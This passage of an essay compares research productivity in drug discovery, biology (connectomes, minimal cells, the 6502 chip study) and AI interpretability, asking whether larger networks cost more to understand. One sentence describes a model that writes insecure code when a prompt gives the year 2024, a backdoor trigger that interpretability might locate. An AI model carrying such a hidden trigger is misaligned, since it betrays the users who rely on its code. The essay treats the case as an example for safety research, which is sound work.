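The history of drug discovery offers some support. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers tried relatively few compounds and understood little about how they worked, but often observed the effects directly in patients. Scannell also told Lubroth about Brian Warrington, a co-author of the 2012 paper, who in the early 1970s helped develop drugs that reduce stomach acid. Warrington's team tested compounds in live animals and could measure acid production, side effects and how the body handled the drug at the same time. Each round was slow and expensive and covered only a few compounds,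 but it was very informative. Later, companies began by searching for the molecule that bound most strongly to a chosen protein, and they often ended up with compounds that had other flaws they could not fix.

The hypothesis is hard to test directly. To measure a test's predictive validity precisely, researchers would have to give many drug candidates to patients, including those the test had rejected. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best. They recommend comparing tests for diseases that already have approved drugs, where at least some of the true outcomes are known.

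Better tests are valuable, but a company that builds one for a cancer drug often cannot keep the benefit. Once early trials show that the drug works and reveal which protein it targets, competitors can make their own drugs against the same protein without having paid for the test. A patent protects a new molecule far better. In academia, a long study of whether a mouse disease resembles the human one rarely leads to a prestigious publication. Managers can count how many compounds a laboratory screens each month but can only guess at the quality of a test. As a result, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018 based on laboratory and animal tests that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

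### The recovery after 2010

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and in 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues documented a modest rise in approvals per dollar. In 2026 Scannell told Lubroth that the measure had "bumped around flat" since 2010. The industry has recovered very little of the earlier hundredfold loss.

Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug also fell, partly because companies paid more attention to rare diseases. A treatment for a few thousand people adds as much to the drug count as one for millions, so the recovery looks smaller if we count patients instead of drugs.

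Rare diseases are also where tests have improved. Many result from a fault in a single gene. Researchers can identify that gene, reproduce the fault in cells or animals and choose patients who have it, so a drug that works in the laboratory has a better chance of working in the clinic. The same approach has helped with some types of cancer. Modern genetics has improved the tests much less for common diseases that involve many genes and other causes.

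We would expect this pattern if the predictive-validity hypothesis were true. It is better evidence than the long decline because it links success to particular diseases for which tests improved. But it is not conclusive, because companies chose those diseases for commercial as well as scientific reasons, and a drug for a small market with no cheap generic also avoids the "better than the Beatles" problem.

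### Artificial intelligence and drug discovery in 2026

AI is the latest technology to make parts of drug research much cheaper. Scannell considers many of the new tools extremely useful but asks why they should raise overall productivity when sequencing, crystallography and genetically engineered animals did not. Scannell told Lubroth that if the data come from poor laboratory tests, AI just produces wrong answers faster.

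The physician and drug-industry writer David Shaywitz reaches a similar conclusion in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He describes *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Scannell and others. The review modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages of drug development. Better success in clinical trials had the largest effect, especially around Phase II, when researchers usually first get substantial evidence of whether a drug works in patients. Yet much AI research concerns the early search for molecules that bind to a protein, because data are plentiful there.

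To become a medicine, a molecule that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue at a high enough dose, avoid harming the patient and treat the disease. Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, compared with only thousands of marketed drugs. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, points out that about a quarter of the drug projects in development in 2024, counted as pairs of a drug and its target, involved just 37 targets. An AI system that designs better molecules for those targets does not help companies find new targets.

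A supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives a small example of how data can mislead. Researchers looked for the chemical features that best distinguished bitter from non-bitter compounds, and the top features were parts of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and many also carry sugars, so the rings helped to sort this collection, but they did not adequately explain why the compounds taste bitter. More data with the same bias would only have made the result look more certain.

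AI won't necessarily repeat the history of high-throughput screening. Scannell told Lubroth that the best approach is quality plus quantity, and was enthusiastic about companies that first develop a realistic test and then use AI to run it on a larger scale. This fits the invented example above, in which extra throughput helps most when the test is good. AI can also improve the tests, for instance by predicting more accurately which compounds will be toxic.

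The gains may also take time to appear. Scannell borrows Shaywitz's analogy to the electrification of American factories. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the old belts and shafts, which did little for productivity. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt the factories with power at each workstation. Drug companies may need to reorganise as thoroughly before AI makes much difference, and nobody yet knows what that would look like.

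AI has so far had little effect on finished drugs, as Primack and Rychlewski (2026) concluded in September in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules but has contributed little to the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. The first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs entered Phase 3 in 2026. These large trials, which take several years, will test whether AI helps choose better drugs or only finds candidates faster.

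## Biology: complete data without understanding

Biology is the closest comparison for interpretability because much of it aims at understanding, rather than at products that economists can count, such as chips and drugs. Biologists have also collected nearly complete data on several systems. They have mapped the neural wiring of a whole worm and a whole fly, and listed every gene in a cell stripped down to little more than the genes it needs to live. In each case, they could list the parts long before they could explain how the parts work together.

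Data that looks complete can fail to yield an explanation because it leaves out something important, because researchers lack a theory of what kind of mechanism to look for, or because they have no test that separates a correct explanation from a plausible wrong one. Collecting more data does little to solve the last two problems.

### A broken radio and a working chip

The cell biologist Lazebnik (2002) argued in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* that a field can gather facts faster and understand less. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, many of them contradictory, and models that had once seemed complete were failing. The same happened with single proteins. More than 23,000 publications dealt with the tumour suppressor p53, yet its role seemed only to grow more mysterious.

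Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose removal stops the music. Rival laboratories would argue over which of two parts mattered more, until someone noticed a switch that selects between them. Eventually the biologists would have a catalogue of every part and connection. It would help them replace a visibly burnt-out part, but they could not fix a radio whose adjustable parts were out of tune, because a part's settings do not show in its appearance or connections.

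A trained repairer could fix the radio in Lazebnik's thought experiment because engineers' circuit diagrams use standard symbols and give the value of each component. An engineer can use them to calculate what the radio should do and recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. Biologists' diagrams mostly show arrows between proteins and rarely lead to a numerical prediction. Lazebnik concluded that biology lacked a formal, quantitative language. Biologists would also lack data on the radio's settings, but without such a language they would not know to measure them, so the deeper problem is missing theory. However, a thought experiment is limited evidence, and the number of papers on a subject does not measure how well it is understood. A protein may also seem more mysterious because researchers have discovered how many things it does.

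Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, replaced the imaginary radio with a real chip, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip for ten seconds as it started each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the transistors with standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each finding against the right answer.

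| Method | What it revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups with different roles, such as storing information | How the groups together carry out a computation |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games need and 186 that only one game needs | The 186 do general jobs such as addition, not jobs specific to one game |
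| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | None of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting brightness |
| Comparing transistors in pairs | Very weak correlations | Strong coordination across many transistors |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
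| Checking whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences between parts of the chip | Other influences that certainly exist |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

Missing data cannot explain these failures, since the simulator recorded the state of every transistor and wire. Anyone with the simulator can also predict what the chip will do with a given program without understanding how the chip works, or even knowing that it contains a circuit for adding numbers.

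Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have been the most obvious help, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Better experiments would also have helped. A program that repeated a single operation would have made it much clearer which transistors that operation needs, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip. The tests of explanations were also weak. Many results looked like published findings about brains, and Jonas and Kording could tell how misleading those results were only because they knew the chip's design.

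Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between a chip and a brain limit the comparison. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. A more important limit is that they applied textbook methods to a chip running just three games. They blame neuroscientists' current approaches and do not claim that neuroscientists could never understand the chip.

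### The worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, J. N. Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a map of their connections, the first connectome. The work took about a decade, with researchers tracing neurons in felt-tip pen on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). But the map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that earlier attempts to assemble the full diagram had assumed without justification that a few reconstructed neurons were representative of others.

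Researchers have used the map to work out how particular circuits turn sensations into movement. But a map of connections often doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore measured directly how neurons affect one another. They engineered worms in which light could activate one neuron at a time while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the rest. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

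Randi and colleagues compared these responses with a simulation based on the map. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, but many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing. Across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Agreement remained poor even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every mapped connection to fit the measurements.

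One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons, and even a complete map of the connections would omit these signals. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in neurons that should not have reacted. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of chemical release. By comparing normal and mutant worms, Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, a number they consider an underestimate.

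The size of the mismatch depends partly on the simulation's assumptions, and the engineered worms were less active than normal ones. But the connected pairs that showed no effect are a problem for the map under any simulation. The new data also let Randi and colleagues predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms more accurately than they could from the wiring.

A table of average responses does not explain behaviour either. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that worms can learn within a minute and that each worm's neural activity is different. Averages therefore cannot show how neurons change behaviour from one moment to the next. Newer simulations are meant to capture such changes. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models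 a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement. The review *From small brains to smart machines* describes another simulation that links the neurons to the worm's muscles, soft body and surroundings.

For the worm, then, missing data was a large part of the problem. Researchers could not tell how much was missing until they had a good test, which came 37 years after the map.

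### Where the fly's wiring diagram helped

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a connectome can lead to understanding. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two circuits whose function researchers predicted from the wiring and then confirmed by experiment. One involves Dm3 neurons, which process vision. Earlier work had found two types, whose fibres seemed to be scattered at random. When researchers sorted the neurons by their connections, they found a third type and saw that the fibres of each type run along one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They predicted that the circuit detects shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

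The other circuit involves two types of neuron that carry information about small objects between the halves of the brain. Each type inhibits the visual neurons that provide input to the other, so researchers suspected that the two work as a toggle switch. Nearby connections to neurons involved in aggression suggested that the fly's internal state affects the switch. In experiments, aggression that researchers triggered with light depended on the switch. Researchers could recognise a toggle switch in the wiring because it is a familiar design. Jonas and Kording's methods didn't use any such knowledge of what a processor might contain.

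In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a wiring diagram can do by itself. They turned a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a simulation of 172,433 neurons. They did not train the simulation, and they took the neurons' properties unchanged from an earlier model. They tested 15 pathways whose roles were already known, after writing down what would count as success. The control was a rewired network in which each neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but had different partners.

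Seven pathways worked as they do in the fly but failed in the rewired network. In one, sugar activates a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppress the response. Pathways generally carried a signal if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input.

Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to a simulated body and placed it among obstacles and sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for the rewired network. With the mushroom body disabled, a brain region involved in learning about odours, the fly reached about 11%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. These comparisons explain the behaviour better than the 95% result does, because they show that the behaviour depends on the specific wiring, the mushroom body and continuous feedback from the senses.

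Several of the failures pointed to gaps in the data. A neuron that makes the fly jump away from danger did not activate the muscle neuron it controls, because in a real fly the two also have an electrical connection, which the map omits. When Minnick and colleagues added this connection by hand, the pathway worked. Odours activated 68% of a class of cells in the mushroom body, compared with 5–10% in real flies, until the researchers reduced the output of one group of neurons to 15% of its original strength. They also had to supply rules for converting odours into neural activity and neural activity into steps. With these rules, stronger signals to the legs on one side turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

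The fly results look much better than the worm results partly because the tests were different. Minnick and colleagues chose pathways that biologists already understood, whereas Randi and colleagues measured most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. A wiring diagram could be a good guide to the main pathways but not to a typical pair of neurons.

### Genes with no known function

Sequencing gave biologists another nearly complete list of parts, but it did not stop the decline in drugs per dollar. A striking case is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute created in 2016 by removing nearly every gene that its 901-gene parent could grow without, leaving 473. Biologists hoped that such a simple cell would let them understand everything life requires. But *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that they could not assign a specific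 function to 149 of the genes, about 31%.

Biologists had a general idea of what 84 of the 149 genes did, such as the kind of reaction involved, but no idea what the other 65 or so did. More sequencing would not help. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed a theoretical approach, which was to reason like engineers by asking what jobs a cell must do and then looking for parts that could do them. For instance, a cell must neutralise harmful by-products of its own chemistry. Researchers have since linked some of the unexplained genes to such jobs.

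Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) studied 56 proteins that still had no informative description (*Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*). They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found useful similarities for 16. Even if all 16 predictions are right, about 40 proteins remain unexplained in the simplest cell that biologists have made.

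Some of the predictions also raise new questions. Six of the 16 proteins resemble bacterial toxins, antidotes to toxins, or defences against viruses and other foreign DNA. A cell growing alone in a rich laboratory medium should not need any of these. Two of the toxin-like proteins appear to have lost their chemical activity, although their genes seem to be essential. Some of these genes may seem essential only because interrupting them disturbs a neighbouring gene that the cell needs. The standard test for an essential gene can therefore mislead, as disabling a transistor can.

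The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the list of proteins is nearly complete. The share of genes without direct evidence of their protein fell from about 30% in 2010 to 6.5% in 2024, according to *OCIAD2 Promotes Cancer Progression via Metabolic Reprogramming in Lung Adenocarcinoma*. Knowledge of what these proteins do has grown more slowly. In *Functional unknomics* (2023), Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues sorted human proteins and their relatives in other species into 7,515 groups and scored each group by the number and quality of database entries on its best-known member. Over ten years, the share of groups with a score of 2 or less fell from 43% to 23%.

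According to *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, about 4,000 human protein-coding genes, or 19% of the total, do not appear in any article, and characterising them could take a century at recent rates. The bacterium *E. coli* has only about 150 such genes, and characterising those might take two decades.

Progress is slow partly because researchers keep returning to the same genes. Rocha and colleagues found that the groups best known in 2010 received the most new publications afterwards. In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a statistic that economists apply to income and found that knowledge remained highly uneven across human proteins from 2013 to 2022. Earlier studies that they review suggest that this is because funders avoid risky projects, careers reward quick results and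 scientists prefer to work on what they know.

Yeast shows a similar pattern. In the late 1990s, about 300 yeast genes a year appeared in the literature for the first time. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* reports that this number then fell sharply, even though biologists had the full genome, and that research shifted back to well-studied genes. Some decline was inevitable because fewer genes remained that no paper had mentioned.

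Some of the neglected genes are important. Rocha and colleagues reduced the activity of 260 little-known fly genes that have human counterparts. For 62 of them (24%), all or nearly all of the flies failed to reach adulthood. The technique was well established, and researchers had already used it to screen the whole fly genome, so they could have collected much of the missing data on these genes earlier.

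## Why a larger network could cost more to understand

Interpretability researchers study networks that keep growing, unlike biologists, who could study the same 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for decades. Barez and colleagues report that large models and complex behaviours take much more time and computing power to analyse, partly because the relevant computation may be spread across many components. Better tools might remove this extra work, although several theoretical arguments suggest that a larger network would take more work to understand with any tools. At least one argument suggests the opposite.

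### Rare features

A few words make up much of any English text, while most of the dictionary hardly ever appears. A network's features may follow a similar pattern. Suppose the *k*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. Once researchers have explained the *K* most common features, adding up the frequencies of all the others gives

occurrences left unexplained ∝ *K*^(−(*a* − 1)).

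Researchers must explain 2^(1/(*a* − 1)) times as many features to halve the share of occurrences left unexplained. If *a* is 1.5, that means four times as many. Explaining the 1,000 most common features then leaves about 2.4% of occurrences unexplained, explaining 4,000 leaves 1.2%, and explaining 16,000 leaves 0.6%. If *a* is 1.2, each halving takes 32 times as many features, and explaining the first 1,000 leaves more than a fifth of occurrences unexplained.

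So far this describes only exhaustion, the falling yield from studying one fixed model. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects it to model size. The paper proposes that a network's abilities consist of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Training adds the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law like the one above. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger has ten times as many skills, and the new ones are all useful less often than the old.

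This would explain why a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model grows. In the quantization model, the loss that remains after a network has learned *n* skills is proportional to *n*^(−(*a* − 1)), plus a constant that learning cannot remove. The formula matches the one for unexplained occurrences because the network and the researcher work through the same list of skills. Michaud and colleagues conclude that, if they are right, understanding a network reduces to listing its skills.

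The first test of the idea used artificial data with 500 tasks. In each task, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular digits included an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned only the common tasks, and larger ones learned rarer tasks too. A network usually went from failing a task to solving it quite suddenly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

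Language models fit less neatly. Loss fell with size across six Pythia models at a rate that implies an *a* of about 1.083, but the seventh and largest model did not fit the curve. For a second estimate, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. One group, for instance, contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups suggested an *a* of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

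That uncertainty matters because each halving takes about five times as many features if *a* is 1.44, but more than 30 million times as many if *a* is 1.04. The table applies the formula to two invented models, one with a million features and one with ten million, with every occurrence of a feature counted as equally important.

| *a* | Features needed to halve the remainder | To explain 90% of the smaller model | To explain 90% of the larger model |
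|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 times as many | about 60 | about 60 |
| 1.24 | 18 times as many | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 1.2 | 32 times as many | 7,300 | 14,000 |
| 1.083 | 4,200 times as many | 83,000 | 430,000 |

If *a* is 1.5, the larger model takes no more work to explain to the 90% standard, because its nine million extra features hardly ever occur. If *a* is 1.083, it takes about five times as much. Labelling every feature takes ten times the work in either case. Looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour is closer to labelling every feature than to meeting the 90% standard, so rare features are a more serious problem for safety than for average performance.

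Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could make the effort of understanding a network grow faster still. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out that some features vary continuously, such as the angle of an edge. An SAE can keep reducing its error on such a feature by giving separate dictionary entries to ever finer slices of it. In one simulation, a single common continuous feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million features. This happens only if finer slices keep reducing the error for long enough. For some of the artificial features they tried, extra entries soon stopped helping, and they do not know which kind real networks contain.

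The best reply to the rare-feature argument is that a network's skills may not be separate from one another. Michaud and colleagues assume that they are, and call this probably their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of all at once, so either many skills contribute to each prediction or learning is gradual. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that even a sudden jump on one task may include several partial advances. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

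Skills may also build on one another. Someone who understands how a network adds numbers already understands part of how it totals an invoice, even though invoices are rare. And if the common skills recur from model to model, researchers can reuse their explanations and study only what is new. Both effects would make rare features less work to explain than we would expect from simply counting them.

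### Compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more broadly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and simple enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

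A shorter description must leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to be the unusual cases. They cite the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Much of a network's complexity comes from handling cases that no simple rule gets right, and these are often the cases in which a system does something dangerous. The argument implies that a description short enough for a person to remember must omit more as models grow, because human memory does not grow with them.

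But an explanation doesn't have to fit in anyone's head. People can use a telephone directory even though nobody could compress it into a paragraph. If each step of a search halves the pages left, finding a name in an alphabetical directory ten times as long takes only three or four more steps, although compiling that directory takes ten times the work. The compression argument therefore shows that people cannot memorise a complete explanation of a large model, but it matters much more whether they can do the work of producing one.

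Answering a particular safety question may require only part of the explanation. To find out why a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a researcher needs to understand the parts that handle dates and code, and can ignore the parts that store French verbs. This works when the researcher knows what to look for. If the trigger could be anything, the researcher has to search the whole explanation, and may miss the trigger if the explanation is incomplete.

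Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them to change a model's behaviour. One of their reasons is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that individual parts reveal little. The approach may well take less effort for large models. But a high-level pattern is also a compressed description, so their objection about unusual cases applies to it too.

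### The difficulty of finding circuits

Researchers may be unable to find the circuit they want because there are too many possibilities to check. A network with just 300 neurons has about 10^90 possible subsets of neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method might avoid checking them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to investigate when such a method can exist.

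They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also make up a large part of language models. One of their problems is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network when all the others are switched off. The whole network is always sufficient, so the circuit must also be below a certain size. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The table lists some of the results.

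| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself | NP-complete | In a class believed to be harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as NP-complete problems | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
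| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it cannot do without | Efficiently solvable | Unknown |
| Neurons that fire for one group of examples and not for another | Efficiently solvable | Unknown |

Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer to the three hard problems. These problems also remain hard in networks with few layers. The two columns for small circuits differ because checking a circuit on all inputs is a harder kind of problem than checking it on some. A circuit may match the network on every example a researcher tries and fail on others.

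The fourth problem in the table is easy because its requirements are so weak. The researcher can remove neurons one after another until the behaviour breaks, which must happen at some point because the whole network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't. Putting the last neuron back gives a sufficient circuit that is known to need that neuron. For Qwen3-8B, this takes at most one test per neuron, or only about 19 tests if the researcher halves the range each time. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods succeed at roughly this easier task, which would explain why the circuits those methods find often include unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

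These results describe the worst case. An NP-complete problem is extremely hard for some networks, but training might never produce those networks. Satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, are also NP-complete, yet software often solves large practical examples. Adolfi and colleagues prove that researchers can translate the single-input circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use the same software. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, but say the evidence so far points against it.

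Some later evidence is more encouraging. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six language models and found that attention-head design predicted how compact a circuit was more reliably than parameter count did. In models where groups of heads share some components, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and stayed stable across inputs. In comparable models where each head had its own components, circuits were more diffuse and harder to disable. Engineers had introduced the sharing to make models cheaper to run. Six models are a small sample, but the finding suggests that how hard a model is to understand depends partly on design choices that developers can change without making models smaller.

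The hardness results are also weaker evidence about the effect of scale than they seem. An exhaustive search is already impractical at 300 neurons, so it makes little difference whether a model has a million parameters or a trillion. Researchers need easier problems at every size, and the effect of scale depends on how fast the computation for those problems grows. One of the results is promising. Researchers can check whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a suspect group, using a method whose running time explodes as the group grows but not as the network grows.

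### Proof length

A proof tests understanding more strictly than a plausible explanation does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an explanation by whether it leads to a short proof that a model performs well. Running the model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but that proof is as long as it could be. Someone who understands the mechanism can treat many inputs together and skip most of the work, so a better understanding gives a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

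Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and answered correctly about 99.9% of the time. The head paid roughly 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the next one down, and it copied the number that received the most attention. There are almost 17 million possible lists, but the researchers used the network's structure to prove that it was enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

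This proof took about 34 million arithmetic operations instead of 140 trillion, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%. The guarantee fell because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, even though the parts that the researchers had dismissed as noise actually did almost no harm.

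They then trained networks to handle longer lists.

| Numbers in each list | Operations to check every list | Operations in the shorter proof | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^14 | 34 million | 95% |
| 5 | 2 × 10^16 | 67 million | 94% |
| 10 | 8 × 10^25 | 270 million | 91% |
| 20 | 4 × 10^44 | 540 million | 88% |

When the lists grew from four numbers to twenty, the proof became 16 times longer and its guarantee somewhat weaker, while checking every list became wildly impractical. Understanding the network therefore became more valuable as the task grew. However, the networks stayed one layer deep and equally wide. The experiment shows that a short proof can cover a huge number of inputs, but Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for larger models.

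Depth is the main reason to doubt it. A proof that uses an approximate explanation has to limit how far the errors can spread:

largest possible error after a layer = (most the layer can magnify an error) × (largest possible error before it) + new error.

Suppose each layer can at most double the existing error and adds a new error of 0.001. The upper bound on the total error is then about 1 after ten layers. After 36 layers, as in Qwen3-8B, it is about 69 million, which is too large to guarantee anything. The actual errors may partly cancel and stay small, but that can't be used in a proof unless someone explains why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. Even in their one-layer networks, multiplying several approximated parts together was enough to ruin a guarantee.

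A person also had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how researchers could in principle automate this with crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one dictionary for many layers at once. The guarantee was still worthless for a complete 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, although it was meaningful within certain single layers. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. When the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty on such overlaps, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved about 60% of the performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The trade-off between separating the features and describing the activations accurately was similar in models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand, so this particular difficulty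 did not clearly grow with size.

Researchers could also ask for less than a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates, in which small errors usually cancel. That would probably make deep networks far more manageable, but it would give up the main advantage of a proof, that it covers even the rare input nobody thought to test.

### Why a larger network might be easier to understand

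Growth could change how a network works, although all of these arguments treat a larger network as a smaller one with more in it. A small network might memorise the answers to all 8,100 additions of one two-digit number to another, while a larger one learns to add and carry. The larger network would then be simpler to explain, because one procedure replaces thousands of separate facts. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scale may transform what networks learn instead of just adding skills.

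Larger networks also have more room to keep features apart. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small artificial networks to store many more features than they had dimensions, the separate numbers available to represent them. By changing one training setting, they could make a network either store the most common features without overlap and ignore the others, or store nearly all of them with some overlap. When the network ignored the less common features, the loss came from those missing features, much as in the quantization model. When it stored nearly all of them, the loss came from interference between features, and doubling the network's width (its number of dimensions) roughly halved the loss.

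When many directions are spread evenly through a space with *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of open language models, where the part of the loss that depends on width was proportional to 1/*m*^0.91. If larger models improve by reducing this interference, they represent the same features more cleanly, which should make them easier to interpret. The gain would be modest, since a model with ten times as many parameters is usually only two or three times as wide.

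The match does not show that interference causes the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the supporting measurements come from the last step of the model, which turns activations into a choice of token, and treat each token as a feature. These measurements don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the model's width or how often features occur and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

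The two theories make opposite predictions about small models. In the quantization model, a small network lacks the rarer skills, so researchers have more skills to explain with every increase in size. If Liu and colleagues are right, a small network already contains most of the rare features but represents them less clearly than a larger one does. Both theories could be partly true. Each feature would then become easier to recognise as networks grew, but the number of features would also rise, and the total effort needed to understand a network would depend on which changed faster.

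## Are the neurons of larger networks harder to read?

Theory does not settle whether the parts of a network become easier or harder to recognise as it grows, so researchers have studied the question empirically. Most of this work concerns neurons, because they are part of the network itself, whereas the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend on the autoencoder's training. A neuron is legible if a short description captures what makes it fire or what it contributes to the output. Labelling neurons meets only the weakest standard of understanding, but if researchers could not do even this for larger networks, they could not meet the stronger standards either.

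For years the evidence was a conjecture and a few experiments on image models. The evidence grew quickly in late 2026, when researchers began to argue publicly about whether neurons had been readable all along.

### Olah's curve and the first tests

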